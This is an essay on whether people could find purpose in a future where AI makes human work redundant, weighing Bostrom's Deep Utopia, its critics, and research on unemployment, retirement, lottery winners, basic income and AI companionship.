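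Alexander's other example, which is close to Joan's life, is a hard-working grandmother who hoped her descendants would remember her. Only they can fulfil that wish. Similarly, if Joan's grandmother hoped that someone in the family would read her letters, a machine can't do that for Joan. But Joan could read a machine's translation in an afternoon without learning Portuguese, which her grandmother never asked anyone to do. Wishes like this can keep people from becoming redundant only to the extent that they specify what someone must do.

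### Predictable sport, settled religion and real danger

Alexander doubts that sport and religion would survive well enough to support Bostrom's defence. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody fully understands talent or training. If scientists did, a computer could predict from a lifter's genes and training plan exactly how much she could lift in two years. The few people with the right genes would compete to follow the perfect plan most exactly, and one of them would lose the gold medal because she missed a session for her mother's funeral.

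Team games would be harder to predict. Alexander imagines a model that gives the Red Sox a 78.6 per cent chance of winning a baseball game, so their opponents could still win. He worries more about a future in which people have robot bodies and the richest player buys the best one. Organisers could give everyone the same body, but they would also have to decide which mental improvements to allow. He expects most sporting "talent" to consist of arguing about the rules.

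Chess is some evidence that people don't mind being worse than machines. Lederman notes that it has never been more popular, more than twenty years after the world champion Garry Kasparov lost to a computer. But two club players still don't know which of them will win, while Alexander's lifters would have to avoid looking at the forecast to have any suspense. In a suggestion similar to Bi's, Bostrom said that ignorance might become scarce and that people might save some mysteries for special occasions, the way they save champagne.

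Religion raises a different difficulty. Alexander supposes that people with vastly greater intelligence work out which religion is true. If none is, they can't get purpose from serving God. If one is, he thinks going to church would be like doing one's taxes. That comparison seems hasty, since the souls in heaven are usually supposed to be certain that God exists, and no one thinks they find worship a chore. He is more persuasive when he asks how people could confess and atone if they could edit the sinfulness out of their brains.

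Alexander liked only one part of the book without reservation: a few brief references to zones where utopia is suspended. Someone climbing Everest in such a zone could not call for a machine to carry her home, and if she fell into a crevasse, she might die. Yudkowsky's worry that an available shortcut spoils a challenge would not apply, because she would have no shortcut.

Once she had fallen, getting out alive would be as real a purpose as any. But she would still have entered the zone to look for trouble. If she shouted that she regretted it, the people outside would have to either rescue her, in which case the danger would no longer be real for any later climber, or let her die when they could easily save her. Alexander asks whether visitors should have a safe word, and whether the law should allow zones without one.

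He also notes that such questions would give people something to do. Philosophers have often considered politics the most human activity, but Bostrom hardly discusses it. A superintelligence might predict the effects of each rule perfectly, but people could still want to decide for themselves which rule to live under. Deciding would give them purpose only if their decision counted, which depends on who governs utopia.

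### Whether a meaningful life has to produce value

Some people in this world will have a purpose and still ask what the point of it all is. Bostrom responds by discussing Thaddeus Metz, a leading philosopher of meaning in life. According to Hammerton, Metz thinks a meaningful life requires a person to bring about something of value as well as care about what is good. Nobody could meet this requirement if machines made all human effort redundant.

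Bostrom replies that people could still orient themselves towards the good by being virtuous and by loving and appreciating the good around them. He says a deep utopia would give them more to love and better minds to appreciate it with, and he asks why that isn't enough.

One reason to hesitate is that love of the good normally shows itself in action. We would doubt that a man loved justice if he admired it from his armchair while the police beat his neighbour outside. But we would doubt him because there is something he ought to be doing. If nobody were suffering injustice, we could infer nothing about what he loved from the fact that he stayed in his armchair. So Bostrom can reply that we expect good people to produce value only because the world is full of things that need doing.

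Metz could reply that an admirer still contributes less than someone who makes things better, even if that isn't the admirer's fault. If two people love music equally but only one composes a great symphony, most of us would think her life has a kind of meaning that the other's lacks.

But Bostrom may not need to reject Metz's requirement completely. If his fifth defence works, human effort isn't entirely redundant. The friend who writes her own wedding speech produces some value, because she gives the bride something she values that no machine could give her, although a doctor who cures a disease produces much more. On Metz's theory, people in utopia might then have some meaning in their lives, but fewer of them could have the kind of life we now admire for its great effect on others.

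Bostrom also offers his own theory, "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose", which Hammerton says combines familiar elements of other theories in a somewhat original way. On this theory, people can find meaning by producing good or by virtuously loving and appreciating the good.

Hammerton accepts that Bostrom has found at least one plausible theory on which life in utopia could be highly meaningful, but complains that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend it against its rivals. Bostrom therefore gives a critic who already holds a theory like Metz's little reason to change her mind. If her theory is right, people in utopia would have too little meaning in their lives, however much they loved the good.

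### Discovery, service and grief

As a child, Lederman hoped to make discoveries. Discoveries are scarce because once someone has made one, nobody else can be the first to make it. If machines make all the discoveries that remain, people can no longer live lives of discovery, and he used to think this might be an irreparable loss.

Lederman changed his mind after imagining that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming did. That would not make Fleming's life any worse, because he would still have saved a great many people from dying of infection. Lederman concludes that discoveries matter for what they bring about, such as understanding, joy or a cure.

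The example shows that being first matters less than it seems. It is less reassuring about the future, when people would lose the chance to be useful. The alien never brought penicillin to Earth, so Fleming's work was just as useful as before. But when an AI discovers a drug, hospitals will hear about it too, and a person who later discovers the same drug will have no patients left to save with it.

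Lederman considers service, meaning work that meets other people's significant needs, clearly good in itself, but he denies that losing it would make the future worse overall. He notes that much work is bad for those who do it, and describes Luo Huazhang, a factory worker in Sichuan who quit his job, cycled to Tibet and wrote a viral post in praise of "lying flat". He also asks what could be more narcissistic than regretting the end of other people's disease because it deprives us of the chance to be heroes.

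This is a strong reply to anyone who would keep disease for the sake of doctors. Luo's story is weaker evidence, because he left a bad factory job when other people still had plenty of use for him, and a person can be glad to leave a job like that and still want to be needed.

Lederman compares what he feels with the decline of the dialects in Val Camonica, the Italian valley where his in-laws live. The villagers once depended on chestnuts, and they have different words for chestnuts that are boiled, dried, or dried and then boiled. Every hundred yards of the path to the summer pastures has its own name. Young people now drive up too fast to use the names, and some buy their chestnuts in a shop. The old people grieve for this but don't want to return to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal. Lederman thinks we could grieve for needed work in the same way, while accepting that the world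 is better without it.

His comparison explains a mixed reaction that both critics and defenders of utopia tend to simplify. It doesn't show that the world would be better on balance. He believes it would be because he expects the love of family and friends, new works of art and artificial projects to more than make up for the loss.

Lederman adds two purposes that Bostrom's examples don't fully cover. One is understanding. Somebody who grasps a mathematical proof or a truth about human existence has gained something, even if a machine discovered it first. Lederman admits that this doesn't console him, since his training taught him to produce knowledge and to value being the first to discover it. He sympathises with Lee Sedol, the Go champion who retired after losing to Google's program, but he thinks future people may rightly care less about being first.

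The other is "self-fashioning", the work of becoming a particular person, with a particular sense of humour, patience and tastes. Lederman says no machine can take over this work. In a plastic utopia, though, a clinic could give Joan any character she asked for. She would still have to choose one, but choosing to be patient would take up much less of her life than becoming patient while bringing up a son.

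Lederman also fears losing his sense of belonging to something larger, and none of these purposes would remove that fear. He doesn't consider himself a star in philosophy, but he understands enough of others' work to feel part of humanity's attempt to gain knowledge and improve the world. If superintelligent machines took over that attempt, their work might be as incomprehensible to him as ours is to a cockroach. People could then have hobbies, friends and rituals and still feel that loss.

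### Whose purposes the book considers

The economist Robin Hanson, reviewing *Deep Utopia* on his blog Overcoming Bias, complains that Bostrom asks what people much like himself would want, whom Hanson describes as leftist academics in rich Western societies. Hanson argues that people from other cultures and earlier civilisations would find much less in the book about how to fulfil their desires. Bostrom says little, for instance, about honour, the pleasure of conquest or having as many descendants as there are stars in the sky.

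Some of these desires would be easier to satisfy than others. Anyone who lived long enough could have as many descendants as there are stars visible at night, which a commenter on the review puts at about 5,000. Honour could survive wherever people kept promises and competed by rules they respected. But a good future need not preserve every purpose that people have cared about. Conquest requires people to conquer, and most of us will think better of a utopia that denies warriors that purpose.

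Hanson also expects future cultures to value very different things from ours, so he doubts both optimistic and pessimistic predictions. People may stop caring about Bostrom's quiet values, but they may also stop minding not being needed. In that case, a desire theorist would have little to object to, except that these people might never have known anything else.

He also finds it unlikely that creatures like us would stay rich, peaceful and in control of such a world for long, and he is more interested in what far more capable beings would do there. Arena Magazine similarly complains that Bostrom never considers how anything other than humans would fare. If most inhabitants had changed beyond recognition, an account of what Joan could live for would apply to only a small part of the population.

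### Which purposes would survive

Purposes that are about getting a result would mostly disappear. Nobody would need to earn a living, cure a disease or study to know something. People could still do these things, but their effort would add nothing to the result. They would also no longer be the first to discover something, unless they agreed to set aside some questions for themselves.

People could still live for games, crafts and difficult climbs, because doing these things oneself is part of the goal. People who train for marathons already devote much of their lives to this kind of pursuit. Such pursuits would be most secure where the outcome remained uncertain and people could resist taking shortcuts. Understanding would still be good to have, but once machines could install it, years of study would be another obstacle that people chose to take on.

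The purposes that would lose least are those where someone has their own reason for wanting a particular person to do something. Bostrom called relationships one of the more plausible sources of purpose that would survive, because people value them partly for the connection to one particular other being. A friend's speech, a daughter's visit and a family's yearly ritual would all remain worth doing even if a machine could do them more skilfully.

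This makes purpose in utopia depend heavily on love and friendship, which critics say such accounts neglect. Joan can keep learning Portuguese because she enjoys it, but she has a better reason to get up in the morning if Rui is waiting to hear how far she has got. She lacks that reason if Rui is a program that feels nothing, because then nobody is waiting. And if her son has found easier company, he may no longer want anything that only she can give him.

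## What is known about people who do not have to work

Many people already live without earning anything. Bostrom gave two examples in 2026 on *Interesting Times*, a New York Times podcast. The blogger The AI Philosopher quotes him as saying that young children don't work for a living and "seem to have a good life", since they spend their time with friends, play games and invent things. Bostrom added that retired people with enough money and perfect health often have great lives too, and that they travel, see their grandchildren, watch films and play golf.

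His examples count against premise 3, that wealth doesn't bring meaning with it and that the technology producing the wealth may do harm. If people who don't have to work already live well, Joan has less reason to worry.

### The charge of freeloading

The blogger replies that Bostrom's utopia would turn everyone into a freeloader. He used to be one, and got school friends to buy his lunch although his parents could have paid. Then he joined a fraternity whose thirty new members had to clean up every night after about a hundred people had eaten. They shunned, mocked or even beat anyone who didn't do his share. He argues that children can play without worry only because adults provide food and running water, and that everyone expects those children to provide for others later, as retired people already have.

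The charge of unfairness doesn't apply to the future Bostrom has in mind. The new members resented a shirker because they had to mop his part of the floor. If a machine had mopped the whole floor, he would have had no work to shirk. No person has to work to produce Joan's groceries, so she takes advantage of no one by eating them, unless the machines that grow them can suffer.

The blogger also thinks that receiving without giving is bad for the person who receives, and machines don't solve that problem. Bostrom partly agrees. In *L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d’années*, an interview with the Swiss news site Watson, he says that many people base their self-esteem on contributing something or looking after others, and that they will lose the ability to do so if AI overtakes humans in every field.

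The blogger goes too far when he concludes that "the only things of value in life are those you earn". Joan's son did nothing to earn her love when he was a baby, and it was probably the most valuable thing he had. But the people in Bostrom's examples are less idle than they sound, so they don't show what happens to people whom nobody needs. A grandfather who spends every Tuesday with his grandchildren may be the reason their mother can go to work, and children spend much of their time learning things they expect to need.

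### Richer countries and the sense of purpose

In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, the economist Betsey Stevenson compares how income relates to life satisfaction and to purpose. She plots countries' average life satisfaction, reported on a ten-point scale between 2019 and 2021, against the logarithm of their output per person, and finds a correlation of about 0.8. Within each of the 25 largest countries, richer households are also more satisfied than poorer ones, and by a similar amount for the same percentage difference in income.

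On a logarithmic scale, every doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction. Going from $2,000 a year to $4,000 adds as much as going from $75,000 to $150,000, so each extra dollar adds nearly forty times as much satisfaction for the poorer person. This is why Stevenson thinks the gains from AI will depend heavily on who receives them.

She finds no income at which satisfaction stops rising, but she doesn't rule one out. The hundredfold growth that Kelsey Piper mentions is a little over six and a half doublings. If each doubling added half a point, a country that now averages seven would end up above ten, the top of the scale. The gain per doubling must therefore shrink at some level of income, but data from today's countries can't show where.

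People in rich countries were much more satisfied with their lives, but people in poor countries were more likely to find them meaningful, according to *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life* (Oishi and Diener, 2014). Oishi and Diener used a Gallup poll that asked people whether they felt their lives had an important purpose or meaning. The poll dates from 2007 and covered more than 140,000 people in 132 countries, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Residents of Poorer Nations Find Greater Meaning in Life*.

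Religion seems to account for much of the difference. Poor countries are more religious, and Stevenson notes that the link between low income and meaning disappears once Oishi and Diener control for religiosity. The association's press release goes further, claiming that countries lose a sense of meaning as they grow richer and religion becomes less central, but a single year's poll can't show how any country changed. *Could Wealth Make Religiosity Less Needed for Subjective Well-Being?* cites studies that followed countries and individuals over time and found that religiosity declined as incomes rose. Those findings fit the press release's claim, but they don't show whether meaning declined as well.

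Differences between countries are also weak evidence of what would happen to one person who became rich. *Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life* reports a correlation of −0.33 between countries' average sense of meaning and their average satisfaction, although individuals who find more meaning in life are usually more satisfied. Suppose that 96 per cent of satisfied people and 92 per cent of dissatisfied people in a poor country find their lives meaningful, compared with 88 and 80 per cent in a rich country. Satisfied people are then more likely than dissatisfied people to find their lives meaningful within each country, even though a sense of meaning is more common in the poor country.

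A Japanese government survey avoids this difficulty by comparing people within one country. Since 2024, respondents have rated their *ikigai*, the everyday Japanese word for what makes life worth living, from 0 to 10. Stevenson reports that people with higher incomes reported somewhat more ikigai, but income had a much weaker connection with ikigai than with life satisfaction. Volunteering and taking part in the community had a much stronger connection with ikigai than income did. The survey can't separate cause from effect, since people who already feel that life is worth living may be more willing to volunteer.

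These results support the more modest half of premise 3. Higher income doesn't reliably bring meaning, and nobody should expect a hundredfold rise in output to supply it automatically. The results are not evidence that people lose meaning when they live without work, because most adults in the rich countries have jobs.

### Losing a job

The best-known study of a community without work took place in Marienthal, an Austrian village whose flax mill closed at the start of the Great Depression. *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (Susskind, 2023) describes what Marie Jahoda and her colleagues saw there. By 1932, three-quarters of the families had no one employed. The villagers had far more free time, but they borrowed fewer library books, left political parties and stopped going to cultural events. Men without jobs walked more slowly in the street and stopped more often.

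This is close to what critics of a workless future fear, but the villagers had lost their wages as well as their work. A man may stop going to concerts because he can't afford them, or because worrying about the rent leaves him no energy for them. Later researchers have tried to separate the two losses by comparing unemployed people with employed people on similar incomes. Susskind reports that the fall in well-being is still substantial after this adjustment, so work seems to give people something besides money.

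Adjusting for income doesn't show what unemployment would be like for someone who was permanently rich. Two people can have the same income this year while one has a secure job and the other has savings that will soon run out. Most of these studies also measure life satisfaction, which can vary independently of a sense of meaning, as the comparison of countries showed.

*Comments on Betsey Stevenson’s article*, written by the economist Ioana Marinescu for the National Bureau of Economic Research, cites a 2009 study by Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter in which losing a job significantly increased people's risk of dying. Marinescu takes this as a sign that being without a job is bad for people, contrary to simple economic models in which work is only a burden. But she also notes that people who lose their jobs typically earn less for a long time afterwards, so poverty may have caused some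 of those deaths.

Shame is another explanation that might not apply in a workless society, because nobody in Joan's town need be ashamed of being out of work if everyone is. The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa argues that people who permanently lose paid work come to see themselves as "freeloaders", because that is how the culture around them describes those who live on benefits. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) tests this idea with German survey data. Unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement age, although they had no job before or after. The main change was that they and others could now call them retired rather than unemployed.

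### Retirement, lottery prizes and a guaranteed income

Retired people are a better comparison for Joan than the men of Marienthal, because most have a secure income and no one blames them for not working. But people in poor health tend to retire early, and poor health can also reduce their sense of purpose, so simply comparing retired and working people is misleading. In *The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life* (2021), Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans instead studied about 8,000 Americans around the ages when people become entitled to a state pension, which gives them a reason to retire unrelated to a sudden change in health. They found that retirement increased people's sense of purpose, mainly among poorer people who left jobs they disliked.

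That result contradicts any general claim that people need paid work to have a purpose. It also makes sense given what many people think of their jobs. Susskind cites surveys in which almost 70 per cent of American workers were not engaged in their work, and almost 40 per cent of people in Britain thought their jobs made no meaningful contribution to the world. When researchers asked people in seventeen advanced economies what gave their lives meaning, only a quarter mentioned their occupation or career.

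The evidence on retirement is less reassuring for people who love their work, who accounted for little of the increase. Retired people have also had decades to prepare, and many chose when to stop working. They still live among people who work, so a retired bookkeeper can help her niece with a tax return or advise the man who took over her job, whereas after advanced AI the niece would ask a machine.

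Chance decides who wins a lottery. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed Swedish players between 5 and 22 years after a draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than comparable players, and the difference showed no sign of fading after a decade. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. So sudden wealth doesn't seem to ruin people in the way popular stories suggest. But earlier research on Swedish winners found that they reduced their earnings only modestly, so this is mostly evidence about people who became richer and kept working.

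In a randomised trial in the United States, 1,000 adults with low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month for comparison (Miller and colleagues, *Does Income Affect Health?*, 2024). The larger payments reduced stress and improved mental health at first, but the improvement in mental health had disappeared by the second year. The trial found no effect on physical health.

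Marinescu cites the trial when she argues that governments could pay people who lose their jobs to AI, especially if AI makes the economy much more productive, but that it may be harder to replace what jobs contribute to happiness and meaning. The trial gives her some support, because it shows that extra money need not make people feel better for long. But it didn't test life without work, since few people can give up their job for $12,000 a year, and everyone in the trial knew that the payments would stop.

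### Work without pay and work without need

Most of this evidence concerns paid work. But a person can lose her pay and still be needed, or stay busy with work that nobody needs any more. Stevenson's history of housework helps distinguish these two cases.

Before washing machines and vacuum cleaners, many women worked from dawn to dusk without wages. They washed clothes they had often made by hand, cooked from raw ingredients and beat rugs. The law and social convention gave them few other options, but Stevenson thinks they found dignity and purpose in their skill and in their ties to family, neighbours and church. When appliances took over much of the labour, women didn't immediately get their time back, because people began to expect cleaner houses, whiter sheets and more elaborate meals. In 1965, American mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework, more than mothers and fathers together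 spend today.

By then the writer Betty Friedan had described the "problem that has no name", many housewives' feeling that their work no longer had a compelling purpose. She wanted women to use the time for education, public life, creative pursuits and, in many cases, paid work, rather than go back to beating rugs. The share of American women in the labour force rose from under a third to 60 per cent by the end of the century.

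Stevenson takes this as a reason to think that people can rebuild their sense of purpose after machines take over their work, if society gives them respected new roles. It may be the closest historical parallel to Joan's problem. But much of the solution was other work that people needed done, and there is none in Joan's world. The housewives who felt they had lost their purpose were also much more useful than Joan is, because they were still raising children and cooking dinners.

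Stevenson would give more recognition to people as parents, neighbours, mentors, volunteers and artists. Most of these roles don't depend on a wage, and the Japanese survey suggests that some of them matter more for ikigai than income does. Very capable machines would threaten some roles more than others. Machines that took a taxi driver's job would also take away the purpose of a volunteer who drives elderly people to hospital, although her passengers might still enjoy talking to her.

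Marinescu puts more trust in people's attitudes. Her example is Hirayama, in Wim Wenders's film *Perfect Days*, who cleans public toilets in Tokyo with great care, listens to Lou Reed on cassette and photographs trees. She says that what he does is unimportant and his life has meaning because he appreciates everyday things and wants to serve others. She compares him to Albert Camus's Sisyphus, who finds contentment in rolling a boulder up a hill forever. If AI freed people from drudgery and gave them enough to live on, she thinks, each could pursue their own ikigai, or reason for living.

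Hirayama is an odd example for this argument because his work meets a real need. His pleasure in trees and music would survive automation, but his sense of service depends on people using the toilets he cleans. If a machine had already cleaned them, he would be much more like Sisyphus. Marinescu herself doesn't think attitude will be enough for everyone. Wages now give people a reason to get up and do something, and she warns that without new social norms or a similar incentive to pursue their ikigai, people could be worse off in a world without work.

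### Why another source of meaning may not be a substitute

John Danaher argues that people can achieve excellence, contribute to society and belong to a community without paid work, and that they could do all of this better in their own time. Susskind has called work "the new opium" because it distracts people from looking for meaning elsewhere. He thinks the importance of work depends on when and where someone lives. Aristotle, for instance, wrote that citizens must not lead the life of artisans or tradesmen, because such a life was ignoble.

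The philosopher Lucas Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, accepts that the importance of work depends on circumstances, but argues that the same is true of its substitutes. A pursuit that could in principle give meaning to a life may do little for someone who has just lost her job. He is writing about a transition in which machines have taken many jobs but much of the population still works.

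Scripter argues in part that where people treat a job as proof of respectability, someone who loses his job may feel like a failure however good his hobbies are. Jobs also let people do things they couldn't do alone. A bridge engineer who loses her job can still draw bridges at home, but she no longer has the firm, budget or site she needs to build one. Scripter takes this point from Tae Wan Kim and Alan Scheller-Wolf, who argue that unemployed people would lose a whole class of opportunities to contribute.

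Scripter favours what he calls "thick" theories of meaning, on which meaning comes from commitments, projects and an identity built up over years, whereas on "thin" theories it depends only on a person's present attitudes. He draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams's idea of a "ground project", which is so central to a person's life that it helps give them a reason to go on living. For some long-distance lorry drivers, driving is such a project. If self-driving lorries suddenly replaced them, a retraining officer could offer equally skilled and useful work, or a well-equipped workshop, and a driver might agree that it was worthwhile but be unable to make himself care about it. Scripter thinks grief is a reasonable response to such a loss, because the driver has lost part of his sense of who he was.

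The argument succeeds against the view that losing work does no serious harm to meaning because other sources of meaning exist. A man whose wife dies is harmed even if he could marry someone else. But the argument doesn't show how long the harm lasts or how many people it would affect. Scripter accepts that people can form new projects, though he says this may be slow and some people never will. He doesn't estimate how many.

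His theory also fits the studies of retirement reasonably well. The people who gained most were leaving jobs they disliked, which had probably never been ground projects. Others knew in advance that their careers were ending and had a respected role to move into. A 50-year-old driver whose firm automates its whole fleet within a year has neither the warning nor the role.

Joan has had fifteen years to recover from the loss of her job. The letters may have become as much a part of who she is as the ledgers were, and Scripter's argument would then apply to them too. If she gave them up because a machine could do the translation, she would have to start again at sixty.

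### When nobody has ever worked

Scripter acknowledges that his argument applies much less to Joan's grandchildren, who will have no career to grieve for. Susskind similarly warns that findings from a society organised around work may not hold in one where most adults have none. Children there would grow up with other ambitions, and schools might prepare them for something other than work. They might never acquire the habits that make unemployment so hard to bear now.

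No society has tried freeing everyone from the need to work. The citizens Aristotle had in mind looked down on manual work and left it to other people, but they still had a city to govern and defend. Working hours have fallen a long way without harm that would make anyone want to reverse the change. In rich countries, the average working week has fallen from more than 60 hours in the late nineteenth century to fewer than 40 today, and the typical American spends a third of their waking hours on leisure and sport, according to The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work*. This is encouraging evidence about free time, but it doesn't show how people would live without jobs, because someone who works forty hours a week, or even the fifteen that Keynes predicted, still has colleagues who notice if she doesn't turn up.

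## Love, friendship and family when machines can give care and company

Many defenders of a future without work count on friends and family to fill the space that jobs leave. Friends and relatives, like colleagues, notice when somebody doesn't turn up. Amodei says meaning comes mostly from relationships, and Altman expects people to go on loving their families. Bostrom spends much of *Deep Utopia* describing how contact with other people could give life enough purpose. They all assume that machines can't make relationships redundant the way they make jobs redundant.

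Joan has some reason to doubt this. Her son used to ring to ask about his tax return or whether she could mind the children, and they would end up talking for an hour about other things. He loves her as much as ever, but machines now do his paperwork and mind the children, so he has fewer reasons to ring.

### What a friend provides and who the friend is

Friends provide things that people could in principle get elsewhere, such as help with moving house, comfort after a bad day or someone to laugh with. Machines already supply some of these. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, a rebroadcast of the Clearer Thinking interview, Spencer Greenberg says a friend still prefers to discuss her problems with him than with an AI, but would rather talk to the AI than to some of her other friends. He found this a little scary because she might prefer the AI to him by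 next year.

If people wanted only good advice and a sympathetic ear from a friend or partner, that friend or partner would be right to worry about being replaced by a machine. But people usually also want a particular person. Philosophers often explain this with a puzzle about trading up. Suppose a man loves his wife because she is funny, kind and good at chess, and then meets a stranger who is slightly funnier, kinder and better at chess. If those qualities were his whole reason for loving his wife, he would have more reason to love the stranger, and it would be sensible to switch. Almost nobody thinks it would be. Niko Kolodny argues in *Love as Valuing a Relationship* (2003) that the man's reason for loving his wife is their relationship, with its shared history. The stranger has no history with him, so she can't take his wife's place, however charming she is.

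Shared history can't be the whole explanation, because people fall in love before they have much of it, and thirty years together are no reason to go on loving someone cruel. But shared history does explain why a machine that did everything Joan's son does for her, and did it better, would not give her a reason to replace him.

Kolodny's account describes the reasons people have but doesn't predict what they will do. Joan and her son can be irreplaceable to each other and still hardly speak. The account also applies best to relationships that already exist, so it offers less reassurance that people will start new ones when easier company is available. Practical needs often bring people together at first, and neighbours who have never needed to borrow a ladder may never find out that they like each other.

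### A child raised by perfect robots

Parenting is the hardest case for anyone who thinks human relationships are safe from replacement by machines. In a passage from *Deep Utopia* that The Independent quotes, Bostrom writes that a superintelligent AI "could build a perfect parent substitute", and that parents who indulged in some "DIY parenting" might then slightly harm their child. Arena Magazine describes the substitute as a nanny "flawed in all the right ways", presumably so that the child still learns to cope with other people's failings.

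Suppose a couple hand their daughter Clara to robots of this kind on the day she is born. She grows up secure, well taught and very fond of them. She had no earlier bond to break, and the robots look after her better than her parents could have. If only the quality of care matters, her parents benefited her by giving her up.

Many people would still feel uneasy about Clara, perhaps because they suspect that nobody loves her. If the robots feel nothing, her childhood is hollow in one of the senses discussed earlier, since she has given her affection to things that can't return it. But if the robots are conscious and do love her, then on Kolodny's account they are the ones she shares a history with, and by the time she is seven, exchanging them for the couple who conceived her would be a serious loss to her. The account gives no special status to human beings or to biological parents.

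People might also feel uneasy on behalf of the couple, who missed raising a daughter. Few of us think a mother is wrong to keep her child even if a neighbour would raise it slightly better. So it seems that parents may impose a slight harm, of the size Bostrom mentions, for the sake of a relationship that both they and the child will value. This becomes harder to defend as the harm grows, and parents who insisted on raising their own children would begin to look selfish if children raised by robots turned out far healthier and happier.

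The version from birth therefore shows that better care doesn't settle who should bring up a child, but not that a child whom machines love is missing anything. Bi told Bostrom he would bet that most people wouldn't want to outsource their whole role as a parent. He may well be right, but that is a prediction about what parents want.

In his reply to Bi, Bostrom changes the case so that the child already has a parent, and a robot that looks exactly the same and is better at parenting takes over without anybody noticing. Suppose a robot replaces the father of Tom, a seven-year-old, one night. It knows all their jokes, does the right voices at bedtime and is more patient than his father was. As far as Tom can tell, his life is the same or slightly better. Bostrom thinks the swap would lose the value of continuing an existing relationship, and that anyone who cares about truth in relationships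 might count it as bad even if it were never discovered.

The swap isolates the value of the particular person better than Clara's story does, because it removes only the father and keeps the care as good as before. But readers also dislike the swap for reasons unrelated to that value, since someone has deceived the child and the father has lost his son.

We can change the story to remove these. Suppose someone tells Tom that a robot will replace his father and be at least as good in every way. Hardly any seven-year-old would agree, and if Tom refused, we wouldn't think he had misunderstood the offer. Or suppose his father died in his sleep and the robot took over before breakfast, so Tom never had to grieve. This is more tempting, and many people in Weijers's experiment were tempted by simulated relatives. But those people would have known what they were choosing, while Tom would spend his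 childhood making birthday cards for his father without knowing he was dead.

A hedonist will say that Tom has lost nothing. For everyone else, the swap is good evidence that a relationship has some value beyond what it provides. It is much weaker evidence about how large that value is, and Bostrom accepts that the robot might be better in some respects.

### Who chooses the recipe

Machines will be able to take over small parts of parenting long before they can replace a parent. In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg says that his daughter loves to bake. His AI agent plans personalised recipes for each weekend, orders the ingredients and offers suggestions during the baking, but he still bakes with her.

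The HotNews.ro article concedes that the arrangement doesn't sound bad, because a busy parent gets help and can concentrate on the important things. But it questions the assumption that time spent looking for a recipe, choosing one and wondering what the child would like is wasted. It distinguishes needless effort from effort that is part of the experience, and gives reading as another example. A summary of Anthony Bourdain's *Kitchen Confidential* would tell people what happens in the book but leave out the voice that makes them want to read it.

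The distinction works well for baking when applied to each task separately. Ordering flour teaches a father nothing about his daughter, but to choose between a lemon cake and a chocolate one he has to think about her, and he might remember that she went off lemon in the spring. If an agent keeps track of her tastes, he no longer has to think about them. After four years of weekends, he could have baked about two hundred excellent cakes with her and know her less well than if he had picked the recipes himself and got some of them wrong.

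Nobody has measured this effect, and whether it matters depends on what the father would have done without the agent. His daughter gains an afternoon with him if he would have spent Saturday answering emails, but loses half an hour with him if they would have chosen a recipe together from a cookery book. He could also let her choose the recipe, since she loves baking.

But the agent also makes suggestions during the baking. A girl who wants to know whether the eggs are stiff enough would once have asked her father, who might have had to admit that he didn't know either. With the agent listening, she is more likely to ask it instead. Zuckerberg expects his plans to bring a "deepening of relationships", but HotNews.ro points out that he never explains what that means. It could mean spending more time together or knowing each other better, and in this example the agent might help with the first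 and hinder the second.

### Company that asks for nothing

Carl Benedikt Frey (2026), who directs a programme on the future of work at Oxford, is more worried about machines as company than as helpers. In an essay for Project Syndicate, he argues that real relationships take effort and involve obligations, reciprocity, selflessness and inconvenience. AI offers a sense of connection that requires none of this, which he calls "consumption dressed up as connection". Because convenience tends to win even when people know the alternative is better for them, he thinks machine company could take up so much of their time and appetite for other people that it displaces the harder activities that give life meaning.

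Frey's evidence comes from older technology. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, people spend less time face to face than they used to, and heavy social media use is associated with lower well-being among the young. Frey says AI isn't responsible for any of this yet. The association with well-being could also arise because unhappy teenagers spend longer on their phones. His examples support the modest claim that easier digital contact doesn't reliably deepen human relationships.

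Obligation may be worth protecting despite its inconvenience, because obligations to others make a person needed. If Joan has promised to sit with a neighbour on Thursday, someone is expecting her. A machine companion that requires nothing of her can comfort her every evening without making her needed in this way.

A company could respond by building companions that do make demands. One might insist on talking about its own day, or sulk when its owner forgot its birthday. If the machine felt nothing, these demands would be another artificial obstacle, like the rules of golf, and the owner could remove them by changing a setting. If it suffered when ignored, the owner would have a real obligation to it, but it would be strange to try to improve human life by creating millions of beings that suffer from neglect.

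A defender might also ask why anyone should object if people prefer machines. One answer is that friendship takes at least two people, so one person's choice affects the other. If Joan's son turns to a machine because it is easier company, she loses his company even if she has never spoken to one herself.

The effect is larger in groups. Suppose four friends have a weekly card game that needs all four of them. Each now has an enjoyable machine companion at home and, independently of the others, stays in with it one week in five. The chance that all four turn up is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent, so they play only about two weeks in five, even though each still wants to play in four. Real friends would ring round and rearrange, so the true loss would probably be smaller. They would lose least if they felt obliged to come, because each would then turn up even when he would rather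 stay in. This supports Frey's emphasis on obligation, since the inconvenience he wants to keep is part of what allows people to rely on one another.

Frey doesn't expect obligations of this kind to survive on their own. He wants new institutions, which he calls "meaning infrastructure", to do what unions, churches, schools and civic associations once did. In them, people who showed up reliably would earn a say in how things were run, and those who mentored others would earn status. A choir already works a little like this, and it would still need its singers to come to rehearsals even if machines sang better.

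### Memory, disclosure and sacrifice

Most writing on AI companions is about present products, some of whose faults are temporary. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) reviews this literature and reports that relationships with chatbots lack several features of healthy human relationships, including sharing experiences over many years, confiding in each other and making sacrifices.

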